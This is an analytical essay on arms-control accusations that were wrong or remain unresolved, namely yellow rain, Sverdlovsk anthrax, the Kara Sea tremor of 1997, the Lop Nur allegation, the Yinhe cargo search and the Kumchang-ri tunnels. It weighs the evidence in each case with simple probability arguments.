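Bee droppings do not cause bleeding or vomiting. Schiefer, a veterinary pathologist who investigated for the Canadian government in 1982, argued that no disease in the region affects people, animals and plants together. He thought it highly unlikely that refugees had imagined or invented the essentials of so many reports. Other defenders of the charge asked why bees should have caused alarm only where Soviet allies were fighting rebels. Katz and Singer add that a quarter of the reported attacks did not involve aircraft, and that 69 took place in Afghanistan, where nobody has recorded such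 bee flights.

The critics blamed the illness on ordinary disease, hunger, explosions, smoke and perhaps tear gas, not on bees. They argued that frightened people had connected the illness with the yellow showers. Schiefer's point about people, animals and plants holds only if a single cause was at work. The pattern of places may reflect where investigators looked, since they searched for attacks where they suspected Soviet involvement. Cambodia had also accused the United States of spraying a toxic yellow substance in 1965, long before the supposed Soviet campaign.

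Robert Gates weakened the claim about Afghanistan at his 1991 Senate confirmation hearing for CIA director. He called the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare there "false" but did not elaborate.

The illness was difficult to interpret even when investigators had access to the site, as a case in Thailand shows. Yellow spots appeared in the border village of Ban Sa Tong in February 1982 after residents saw an aircraft. Robinson and colleagues report pollen, very low levels of trichothecenes and no unusual illness. Schiefer cites a Canadian medical team that visited about four weeks later and found an unusual amount of illness in the affected villages, mostly abdominal pain. Villagers who had just seen an aircraft and yellow spots might well have paid more attention to ordinary stomach aches, so the Canadian finding is at best weak evidence of poison.

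Katz and Singer made the most systematic case that the attacks had happened. They divided the evidence into 12 blocks, rated the reliability of each and scored how strongly it supported three explanations. On average, deliberate attacks scored 7.6 out of 10, natural events 5.4 and fabrication 3.0. They concluded that chemical or toxin attacks had taken place, but they could not say which poison was used or who was ultimately responsible.

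Their scoring has a serious weakness. They counted detailed reports of attacks as strong support for real attacks and as no support for natural events or fabrication, but mistaken and invented stories would also reach investigators as reports of attacks. They never estimated how probable such reports were if no attack had happened. They acknowledge that their judgements may be biased and invite others to change the scores.

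Tucker raises the narrower possibility that Vietnamese and Laotian forces used an unidentified chemical instead of a toxin. He cites a 1969 US military memorandum about four incidents in which communist forces seemed to use an unknown incapacitating agent against American troops. The pollen and the toxin tests provide little evidence for or against this possibility. The unreliable interviews and missing munitions count against it, but they don't rule out occasional use.

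The United Nations General Assembly voted for an inquiry into the allegations in December 1980, but Laos and Vietnam refused to let investigators in, so the experts had to rely on interviews with refugees. In December 1982 they reported that they "could not state that these allegations had been proven", but could not disregard circumstantial evidence that someone might have used a toxic chemical.

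The US government later repeated the charge in its annual compliance reports. Tucker in 2001, Distillations in 2018 and Zadrozny in 2021 all reported that it had not withdrawn the charge. Zadrozny was introducing a 2012 interview in which Gary Crocker, who had led the State Department's investigation, still defended the charge.

### Sverdlovsk, where the accusers were right

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. American intelligence suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory, and in 1980 the United States raised the outbreak with Moscow as a possible violation of the biological weapons treaty. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Many Western scientists, including Meselson, thought this plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from infected meat.

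The accusers were right, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team that went to the city and traced where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, and animals had died of anthrax further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. An escape of spores would produce this pattern, while contaminated meat would do so only by an extraordinary coincidence. When Katz and Singer tested their scoring method on the Sverdlovsk evidence, it also pointed to an accident at a weapons facility.

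The Soviet Union had been running a huge secret biological weapons programme in violation of the treaty. In the 1986 interview with Arms Control Today, Meselson had said that there was "not a single substantiated violation" of it, which was a fair description of what had been proved. Crocker later treated Meselson's scepticism about the Soviet programme as a reason to distrust him on yellow rain.

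The secret programme raises the prior probability of Soviet toxin warfare, but it does not strengthen the yellow rain evidence. If it raised the prior from 10% to 50%, the blood tests, with a likelihood ratio of 1.7, would raise the probability only to 63%, and the pollen would still have to be explained. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of one part of the programme, said that the Soviet Union had stopped work on toxins for battlefield use after 1973. He did not know about every part of the Soviet effort, so his testimony is not decisive.

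Investigators eventually reached Sverdlovsk and could compare the victims' movements with weather records, but they never got similar access to the alleged attack sites in Laos.

### What the charge cost

Three US Army scientists concluded in 1994 that the yellow rain inquiry was "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation". Officials in Washington had answered doubts by citing secret evidence that outsiders could not check. The affair also harmed US allies. The British government said in June 1982 that mycotoxins had probably been used, but did not publish Porton Down's negative results until May 1986.

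Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, defended the decision to speak out. He told Tucker that the evidence might not have been enough to convict, but that waiting for scientific proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. A risk that large justifies expressing concern publicly and demanding access, but not telling the world that there was physical proof on the basis of one unconfirmed laboratory result.

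The affair also hurt the biological weapons treaty. Meselson complained in 1986 that a defence trade journal had called the treaty a "flop" and implied that yellow rain was the reason. The treaty allowed states to consult each other or complain to the UN Security Council, but it provided no inspectors. In 1987 the General Assembly set up a separate procedure under which the Secretary-General can investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (2025) notes that the treaty itself still gives nobody a mandate to investigate such attacks.

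For many Hmong, the argument about bees sounded like a denial of what had happened to them. Whatever the yellow spots were, aircraft and artillery had heavily attacked their villages, and tens of thousands had fled. In 2012 the American radio programme Radiolab interviewed a Hmong survivor with the help of his niece, the writer Kao Kalia Yang. When one of the hosts dismissed her uncle's account as hearsay, she protested, upset, and the host later suggested that she was trying to "monopolize" the story.

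## The Kara Sea earthquake of 1997 and false alarms in nuclear test monitoring

In August 1997 the United States complained to Russia about a secret nuclear test that almost certainly never took place. The evidence was a small tremor near a Russian test site, which seismologists soon identified as an earthquake under the Arctic Ocean. Washington dropped the accusation after eleven weeks, although it did not withdraw the yellow rain charge. Stations in several countries had recorded the tremor, so outsiders could check the official interpretation.

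A test would have gone against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. Russia and the United States had both signed it in September 1996. It has still not entered into force, because all 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first, and nine have not.

### From the tremor to the withdrawal

The tremor came at 2:11 Greenwich time on Saturday 16 August, according to the Russian atomic energy ministry's statement to Bellona (1997), a Norwegian environmental group. It was near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons until 1990. About an hour later, computers at a prototype of the treaty's data centre in Arlington, Virginia, had located it automatically. In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, the Columbia University seismologists Richards and Kim (1997) report that this first location was close to the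 offshore position the centre's analysts later published.

On 18 August the CIA sent senior officials an urgent secret alert in which a scientific committee from several agencies said that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya. The National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, called a meeting two days later and ordered an all-out effort to get an explanation. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow delivered another (Smith, 1997, *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, Washington Post).

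On 21 August, Frode Ringdal, the director of the Norwegian seismological centre NORSAR, sent a fax to Ralph Alewine, who ran the Pentagon's office for nuclear treaty programmes. Ringdal placed the event "quite confidently" offshore and at least 100 km from the test site.

The suspicion became public a week later, when the Washington Times ran the story on 28 August. A Pentagon spokesman told reporters that "a seismic event with explosive characteristics" had occurred near the Russian test range, but that the government had reached no conclusions. Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, called it an ordinary earthquake. Cerniello's *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site* quotes the Republican senator Jon Kyl asking when the administration would "get serious about Russian violations".

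On 4 September the Air Force centre that had overestimated Soviet yields finished a classified study. The centre located the event at sea, about 130 km southeast of the test site, and judged that it was probably a natural earthquake. In late September one official still called the event "unresolved", and another said it was open to "alternative interpretations".

The CIA formally dropped the claim on 4 November, after its director, George Tenet, asked four experts to review the evidence. They were a former deputy director of the agency, the physicists Sidney Drell and Eugene Herrin, and a vice president of Sandia National Laboratory. They found that the event was "almost certainly" unconnected with the test site and was not nuclear. Russia had meanwhile demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster.

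The alert of 18 August was defensible, since policymakers had asked the agencies for very fast warnings. The complaint to Moscow is harder to defend. Automatic locations are sometimes wrong, but a position at sea had already been recorded, and a few more days of analysis would have confirmed it.

Sykes, who supported the test ban, suspected that officials had leaked the story to discredit it, and he accused Alewine of giving the Washington Times misleading information. But Alewine may have been repeating approved text, since the sentence the newspaper attributed to him matches a statement that the National Security Council had prepared in case of a leak.

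### How seismologists cleared Russia

Shear (S) waves, which move the rock from side to side, travel at little more than half the speed of compressional P waves, so the delay between the two grows with distance. At typical speeds of 8 and 4.5 km per second in the upper mantle, each extra kilometre adds

1/4.5 − 1/8 ≈ 0.097 seconds

At station KEV in northern Finland, the delay on 16 August was about eight seconds longer than it had been for a Soviet test on Novaya Zemlya in 1990. This difference means the tremor was about 82 km farther from KEV than the test site is, which by itself rules out an explosion at the site.

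A delay at one station gives only the distance to the source, which could lie anywhere on a circle around the station. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, also used the delay at a station on Spitsbergen and placed the source under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km southeast of the site.

With more stations, a computer tries out positions and origin times until the predicted arrival times fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. Analysts use the remaining mismatch to calculate an error ellipse, a region that should contain the true position 90% of the time. If the assumed wave speeds are wrong, the whole ellipse can shift. Richards and Kim therefore compared ellipses based on different models of the Earth's structure. All of them lay entirely offshore, in the Kara Sea. The water is about 400 metres deep, and a nuclear test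 there would have required a vast drilling operation or left signs in the water or the air.

The waves also pointed to an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces mainly P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, and this shearing produces strong S waves. Analysts compare the ratio of S to P waves with the ratio recorded at the same station for known explosions, because the rock they travel through alters both kinds of wave.

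The best station for distinguishing an earthquake from an explosion, an array in northern Norway, was out of action after a power surge. A nearby station, KEV, is not part of the treaty's network but had records of Soviet tests. The S waves it recorded on 16 August were stronger, relative to the P waves, than those from three nuclear explosions, which suggested an earthquake. An aftershock four hours later was also consistent with an earthquake, since a small explosion on Novaya Zemlya would not have produced a detectable aftershock.

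Two details in the press had seemed to suggest an explosion. The waves began very sharply, but earthquake waves also do so in some directions from the fault. The reported depth was zero, which the Washington Times said did not fit an underwater earthquake, but nobody had measured that depth. Without a station close to the source, analysts cannot calculate the depth of a small, shallow event, so they set it to zero and solve for the other quantities. Sykes thought the data would probably fit any depth down to 30 km.

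The reported size varied as well, and the highest figures made the event look more like a useful weapons test.

| Source | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| Prototype data centre | 3.9 |
| Washington Post | 3.8 |
| Los Alamos study | about 3.6 |
| Richards and Kim | about 3.5 |
| Sykes | 3.25 |

The data centre had averaged readings from two stations without correcting them. Scandinavian stations stand on old, cold rock that transmits waves well, like that under eastern Kazakhstan, so they tend to record large amplitudes. Stations elsewhere bring the average down for a big event, but a small event registers only at the stations with the strongest signals, so its average comes out too high. Sykes avoided this problem by comparing the tremor with a nearby 1986 earthquake whose corrected magnitude was 4.26. The 1997 tremor's amplitudes at three Scandinavian stations were about a tenth as large, which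 made its magnitude about one unit lower.

If the event had been an explosion at the test site, a magnitude of 3.25 would have meant a yield of about 50 tons of TNT. In Evernden and Marsh's formula, a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.8 units of magnitude. On that scale, the data centre's figure, which was 0.65 units higher, would mean a yield about 6.5 times as large. That is roughly 325 tons, within the range of 100 to 1,000 tons that the Washington Times had reported.

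By the autumn, seismologists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada largely agreed that the event was an earthquake. The CIA's panel, however, said that experts could not tell with certainty "whether the Kara Sea event was an explosion or an earthquake". The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* described this as at odds with the views of many respected seismologists. The panel may have been thinking of a conventional explosion at sea, but its caution also let the agency withdraw the charge without conceding that outside scientists had correctly identified the event weeks earlier.

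### Activity at the test site

The CIA's analysts had reason to expect a test. In the preceding months, American satellites had detected trucks, helicopters, cables and technicians plugging holes at Novaya Zemlya, much as they had before earlier nuclear tests. Mikhailov had also visited. The panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments there in mid-August.

Russian officials said that these were subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress or shatter nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty permits them, and the United States conducted two in Nevada in 1997. They need much of the same equipment as a nuclear test, so the activity was almost as likely if Russia was complying with the treaty as if it was violating it. The activity should therefore have raised the prior probability of a violation only modestly.

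Even if the activity had greatly raised the probability of a test, the location should have lowered it again. If the activity had raised the probability from 1% to 20%, and an earthquake was 100 times as likely as a test on the island to be located far out at sea, the location would have reduced the probability of a test to about 0.25%. Some officials avoided this conclusion by imagining that Russia had fired a small device just after the earthquake, or had buried two devices under the seabed, one for the main shock and one for the aftershock. Sykes called these scenarios old and discredited. They also make the suspicion impossible to refute, because any earthquake could hide a test.

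Such coincidences are not very surprising. If a site is visibly busy for three months of the year, about a quarter of nearby earthquakes will happen during those months. That same year, an earthquake somewhat larger than the one in the Kara Sea struck the American test site during preparations for a subcritical experiment.

Analysts could also have consulted the record of earlier events in the region. Sykes counted five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya since 1986, including the one in August 1997. Defense Department officials at first called four of them, including the 1997 event, suspicious or ambiguous, but later study identified all five as earthquakes. British seismologists showed that the 1986 event was 24 km deep, far below any borehole. The smallest, in January 1996, had a magnitude of 2.4 and was more than 200 km from the test site, but the Washington Times reported it as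 a suspected nuclear test.

Officials also missed a clue in the dates of the earlier events. Of the 42 underground explosions that the Soviet Union acknowledged on Novaya Zemlya, 40 took place between 27 July and 7 November, and none between 4 December and 7 May. Two of the suspect events occurred in the Arctic winter, on 31 December and 13 January. Three earlier false alarms are too few for a reliable error rate, but they were a good reason to wait for the seismologists before complaining to Moscow about another event.

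### More sensitive networks and more doubtful events

The treaty's International Monitoring System uses seismometers, underwater microphones and low-frequency sound sensors to detect explosions, and it samples the air for radioactivity. By February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were certified. Richards and Kim predicted in 1997 that the system would produce many more "problem events".

Monitoring smaller events produces more false alarms because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. As a rule of thumb, lowering the magnitude threshold by one unit brings in ten times as many earthquakes. If a region has 50 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, a method of analyzing seismic waves that mistakes 1% of earthquakes for explosions will produce an average of one false alarm every two years. If better instruments extend monitoring down to magnitude 3, the same method will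 produce five false alarms a year from about 500 earthquakes. The real increase may be steeper, because weak waves reach fewer stations, which widens the error ellipse around the estimated location and makes the ratio of S to P waves less reliable.

Mines add to the number of seismic events that analysts have to review. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings of part of western China for signals that resembled those of past events. His automatic search found 30 events over three days in June 2020, while the official bulletin listed one. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested to him that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. Analysts would still have to check the events, since no one had reviewed the computer's matches.

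The treaty's data centre publishes the time, place and size of each event, but it is not allowed to say whether the cause was an earthquake, a chemical explosion or a nuclear test. The treaty leaves that judgement to governments, as the United States and some other countries insisted during the negotiations. This rule keeps the centre from making a mistaken accusation or publicly contradicting one. In September 1997 the Pentagon withdrew its permission for the director of the prototype centre to present the basic data on the Kara Sea event to a scientific conference.

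Once the treaty is in force, a government that suspects a nuclear test will be able to ask the other state for clarification, directly or through the treaty's organization, or request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council will have to approve an inspection before a team can search for evidence around the event's estimated location. The vote protects states from inspections on flimsy grounds, but it also means that a suspicious government must persuade others, who may not have seen its secret intelligence. These procedures were not available to the Clinton administration in 1997 and are still not available.

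### The Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 23 September 1997, while his officials were still describing the Kara Sea event as unresolved. Critics thought the event showed that Russia was cheating, or at least that nobody could verify a ban on small explosions. But the network had easily located the event, which was about magnitude 3.5, so Richards and Kim thought it could monitor the Russian site down to magnitude 3. That corresponds to about 50 tons of TNT for an ordinary underground test.

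They conceded that magnitude 3 could also correspond to an explosion of a few kilotons if Russia muffled it in a huge underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Sykes thought this impractical on Novaya Zemlya. Decoupling works best in salt, and no salt deposits are known there. He estimated that the local rock would reduce the signal from a test of a few kilotons by no more than a factor of two.

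He also warned that the Senate would probably reject the treaty if officials kept calling the event ambiguous. The Senate did reject it in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Approval required 67 votes, so the false alarm would have been decisive only if it lost the treaty 19 votes, and there is no evidence that it did.

Other causes were more immediate. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2000), Sykes himself noted that the majority leader, Trent Lott, had scheduled the vote in haste on 30 September. Three days later, the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor low-level tests, and Sykes considered this report among the most damaging articles. The 1997 panel had similarly said that the Kara Sea affair demonstrated how hard such tests are to identify. At most, the false alarm strengthened an objection that the treaty's opponents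 already had.

### A tremor near Lop Nur

The dispute has since moved to explosions so small that seismometers may not detect them. Governments understand the treaty to forbid any explosion with a self-sustaining, or supercritical, chain reaction, however little energy it releases. American compliance reports have accused Russia of conducting supercritical tests despite its declared moratorium. An August 2019 report also expressed "concerns" about China, saying that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) notes that the report did not conclude that China had violated the treaty.

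On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He added that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The text of his speech is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). China, which has signed but not ratified the treaty, called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. In October 2025 President Trump had ordered a return to testing "on an equal basis".

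The treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026), replied the same day that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that China's ambassador in Vienna soon cited this reply in his country's defence. It was weak support because the network can identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so the lack of a detection is very little evidence against a smaller or muffled test.

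The United States presented its evidence on 17 February. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, about 720 km away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that six days later in Geneva he called it "a probable explosion" and said that the signals did not resemble those of mining blasts. He estimated the yield at 10 tonnes, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar.

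In a second statement, also on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", but that these data alone could not establish the cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found the change from the first statement puzzling. The two statements are compatible, because a tremor too weak to classify is not "consistent with" a nuclear test in any useful sense, but the first gave the impression that the instruments had recorded nothing.

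Independent seismologists at NORSAR said that they could neither confirm nor refute the charge. They found that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as expected from an explosion, but cautioned that earthquakes can look like this too, especially when there is only one good station. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence".

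Different priors could explain why NORSAR and the State Department read the same trace so differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that a single station records a pattern like this one in 90% of small explosions and 20% of small earthquakes, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5. An analyst who began with a 5% probability of an explosion would end at 19%, while one who began at 30% would end at 66% and could honestly call an explosion probable. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had other intelligence that might justify a high prior.

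Location evidence cleared Russia in 1997 but is of little help here. Osugi notes that the positions published by the CTBTO are well over 100 km from the test site. They are also about 60 km apart, so if both were accurate, a single explosion could not explain the two signals. But NORSAR warns that these recordings cannot be used to locate the source precisely, so a source at the test site remains possible.

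Decoupling makes the charge even harder to test. According to the National Academies, a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, and one in salt by a factor of up to 70. A signal with an apparent yield of 10 tonnes could come from a hidden test of 200 to 400 tonnes in rock like that at Lop Nur. This would match DiNanno's "hundreds of tons", but it does not independently support his claim, because almost any small tremor could be interpreted as a militarily useful test by assuming a large enough decoupling factor.

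Nobody has announced a detection of radioactive material from the event, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the charge. The public evidence justified an alarm and questions to Beijing, but not the certainty with which DiNanno announced a test. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, points out that the CTBTO cannot take the matter further without inspections or formal consultations, and that an answer has become harder to find over the years.

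Larger tremors near Lop Nur are easier to judge. A magnitude 4.8 tremor occurred close to the site in February 2022. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) could compare recordings from several stations with those of earlier events, and their paper, *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, reports that the tremor resembled the region's earthquakes more than past nuclear tests.

To identify weaker explosions, seismologists need closer stations and better reference recordings. Yeaw says that China has refused to allow stations as near to Lop Nur as those the United States permits around its Nevada site. Sykes proposed in 1997 that the nuclear powers set off announced chemical explosions of 20 to 50 tons at the American, Russian and Chinese test sites, with foreign observers present. On 30 September 2026 the United States carried out an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of low-yield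 tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). An American experiment can improve the general methods, but seismologists would need an explosion of known size at Lop Nur to learn how explosions there appear in recordings from Kazakhstan.

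## Two accusations tested by a visit, the Yinhe and Kumchang-ri

Foreign inspectors have not examined the ground at Lop Nur, so the charge about 2020 remains open. Inspectors did physically check two American suspicions in the 1990s, and found nothing either time. The 1993 search of a Chinese ship followed a public accusation, but American officials were more guarded about the North Korean tunnels they visited in 1999.

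### The voyage of the Yinhe

The Yinhe, a container ship, left the Chinese port of Dalian on 15 July 1993. American intelligence had learned earlier that summer that Iran had ordered a large quantity of chemical weapon ingredients from China, and it tracked and photographed the ship from its departure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993). Officials believed the ship was carrying thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make both mustard and nerve gas.

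John Tkacik, then the State Department's chief intelligence analyst for China, recalled in 2001 that "we thought this was solid gold intelligence" (van Heijst 2018, in *Spy vs Spy*). The report went into the president's daily briefing, and the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, insisted on stopping the delivery. The CIA feared that China would get rid of the evidence if anyone mentioned the ship, so American diplomats first asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether selling such a chemical to Iran would be illegal. The ministry said it would, and the ambassador raised the Yinhe only after it had left Chinese waters.

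Tkacik says that customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest, but the containers stood so close together that nobody could open its doors. In Jakarta, American military attachés watched the ship throughout its 12 hours in port. Tkacik was speaking from memory, and some of his dates do not match the press reports.

The United States at first asked China privately to recall the ship. In early August China made the dispute public, denied the charge and accused the United States of bullying. American officials responded by treating the allegation as fact. "We know these chemicals are bound for Iran's chemical weapons plants," one intelligence official said, and put the amount at "tens of tons". The State Department's spokesman, Mike McCurry, spoke of a "clear violation" of international agreements. Secretary of State Warren Christopher promised to keep "those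 chemicals" out of the wrong hands, The Independent reported.

China and Iran had both signed the Chemical Weapons Convention that January, but it did not take effect until 1997, so its challenge inspections were not yet available. The United States also had no right to board the ship on the high seas. Several Gulf states refused to let it dock, and it waited for weeks while a supply vessel brought food and water. President Jiang Zemin personally assured visiting American congressmen that the chemicals were not aboard, and China offered a check in Dubai, according to The Independent.

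Negotiators working mostly in Beijing settled on the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi Arabia was on good terms with both sides and had bought missiles from China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993). American officials avoided calling the arrangement a "deal", because China did not accept that its shipping was negotiable.

Chinese and Saudi officials carried out the search in consultation with American experts. On 2 September, Beijing announced that the cargo bound for Iran contained no weapons chemicals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993), that cargo filled only about 25 of the ship's 600 containers, and the search continued. Tkacik says the Americans had gone straight to the container they wanted and found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff". On 4 September, 51 days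 after the ship left Dalian, the State Department admitted that the inspection of all 600 containers had "revealed no evidence of these chemicals aboard that ship".

### What the empty containers proved

Some officials still believed the original intelligence. They told the Los Angeles Times (*No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*) that the crew must have secretly unloaded or dumped the chemicals. "You can't track a ship minute by minute," one said.

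Tens of tons of chemicals would have filled a container or more, so a search of the whole ship would almost certainly have found them if they were still there. An empty search therefore left two possibilities: nobody had loaded the chemicals in China, or somebody had removed them on the way. Suppose officials had been 90% sure beforehand that the chemicals were aboard when the ship left. How sure they should have been afterwards depends on r, the chance that a crew carrying such a cargo would have got rid of it unnoticed:

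P(loaded in China, given an empty search) = 0.9r / (0.9r + 0.1)

| Chance of unnoticed removal (r) | Probability that the chemicals had been aboard |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 82% |

The officials could remain confident only by assuming that their own surveillance had been poor. The South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US bad light* made this point at the time, noting that the US Navy had watched the ship closely all the way. Tkacik's account makes removal look even less likely, because somebody would have had to empty a container that customs officers could not open in Singapore, and then fill it with toys and pens.

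More likely, the chemicals never left China. Di Hua, a researcher at Stanford University, argued in 1994 that they had been on the ship's first manifest but that Chinese customs had restricted them. If so, the Americans were right about the order but wrong about the cargo. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* quotes James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, as saying that the Americans "fell right into" a trap and "looked like a bunch of Keystone Kops". Tkacik says that his colleagues never worked out whether China had set them up or they had simply been unlucky. The search could not settle this because it showed only what was on the ship when it reached Dammam.

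### "Unfortunate"

McCurry called the inconvenience to the ship and to the two governments "unfortunate" but did not apologize. He said the information had come from "a number of credible sources" and that the dangers of proliferation required the United States to act on such evidence. Robert Gates, the former CIA director, said a government with an aggressive policy would not be right every time. An unnamed senior official said it didn't matter "whether it was on the ship or not", because other countries would notice that the United States was prepared to act.

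McCurry's defence justifies seeking an inspection, but not saying "we know" before it happened. The unnamed official's argument is worse, because a government gains less by keeping its cargo legal if the United States pursues ships whether or not they carry anything illegal.

China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. It received neither. In late August the United States had imposed trade sanctions over missile parts that it said China had sent to Pakistan. Chinese officials now described both charges in the same words, to suggest that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could also be wrong about the missiles. One error is a reason to trust an agency's other claims somewhat less, but it has no bearing on the separate evidence about Pakistan.

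Tkacik said in 2001 that Chinese officials had cited the Yinhe ever since the search as a reason not to listen to American intelligence. Chinese media say that the United States cut off the ship's GPS signal, and give this as a reason China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou. Thirty years after the search, the EurAsian Times' *"Breathing Fire" After Yinhe Embarrassment* described BeiDou as a way to prevent a repeat.

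Gates worried that the failure would make American officials "super-cautious", and the Wisconsin Project, which tracks the arms trade, later suggested that they had become reluctant to confront China without conclusive proof. But they kept intercepting cargo. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq* describes the seizure in a Saudi port that December of a mislabelled Chinese shipment of ammonium perchlorate, a rocket fuel ingredient, apparently meant for Iraq. A similar dispute arose in April 2026, when American forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship and President Trump said that it held "a gift from China". China denied this, according to The Standard's *China denies US detained ship in Middle East contained gift for Iran*.

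### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Building another graphite-moderated reactor, the type it had used to make plutonium, would have violated the agreement. In August 1998 the United States began pressing for access to a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, northwest of the nuclear centre at Yongbyon.

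FAS's *Kumchangni* summarizes South Korean reports of high-voltage wire around an artificial lake, a large military guard and a cavern big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. Kim Deog-ryong, an opposition politician in Seoul, claimed that the site would house reactors and a reprocessing plant, and that North Korea would soon be able to make plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. He cited elite engineers, electric wiring and a dam at the site as proof.

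None of this was strong evidence, because a conventional military site might well have the same features. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, wrote that he had seen on his visits that North Koreans put many kinds of facilities underground. He thought intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence American policy, and he recommended demanding an inspection before drawing conclusions.

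The State Department was more careful than in 1993. It said only that the site could be part of a revived nuclear programme, and treated the suspicion as a reason to ask for access.

Gaining access to Kumchang-ri took nine months. The American envoy, Charles Kartman, held 12 hours of talks in Pyongyang in November 1998 but did not get acceptable terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea at first said that the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to show them, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. Its officials also said the site was related to national security but was not nuclear, according to the Arms Control Association. Kartman and the North Korean vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, reached agreement in New York in March 1999. North Korea would allow "satisfactory access" in May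 and further visits later, and the United States would "take a step to improve political and economic relations", according to the text published by the Acronym Institute.

### Three days underground

A team of 14 Americans visited the site from 20 to 22 May. They measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, crossing them several times by a route they chose. According to the State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), most of the tunnels were still bare rock and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The team saw no attempt to hide any part of the complex.

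The department concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or unfinished. Its existing size and layout made it unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to reprocessing, though North Korea could adapt it "with substantial modifications". The department therefore said only that the site did not violate the agreement "at present".

Before the visit, Henry Sokolski, a critic of the deal, objected that North Korea had had almost a year to "clean out" the site, as CBS News (1999) reported. The Nautilus Institute's *The Kumchangni Inspection and Perry's Visit to North Korea* also raised the possibility that North Korea had removed a facility and was hoping inspectors would be unable to tell. The objection is weaker here than it would be for a ship's cargo, because workers can take machines out of a tunnel but cannot easily turn a finished reactor hall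 back into rough rock or change a cavern's dimensions.

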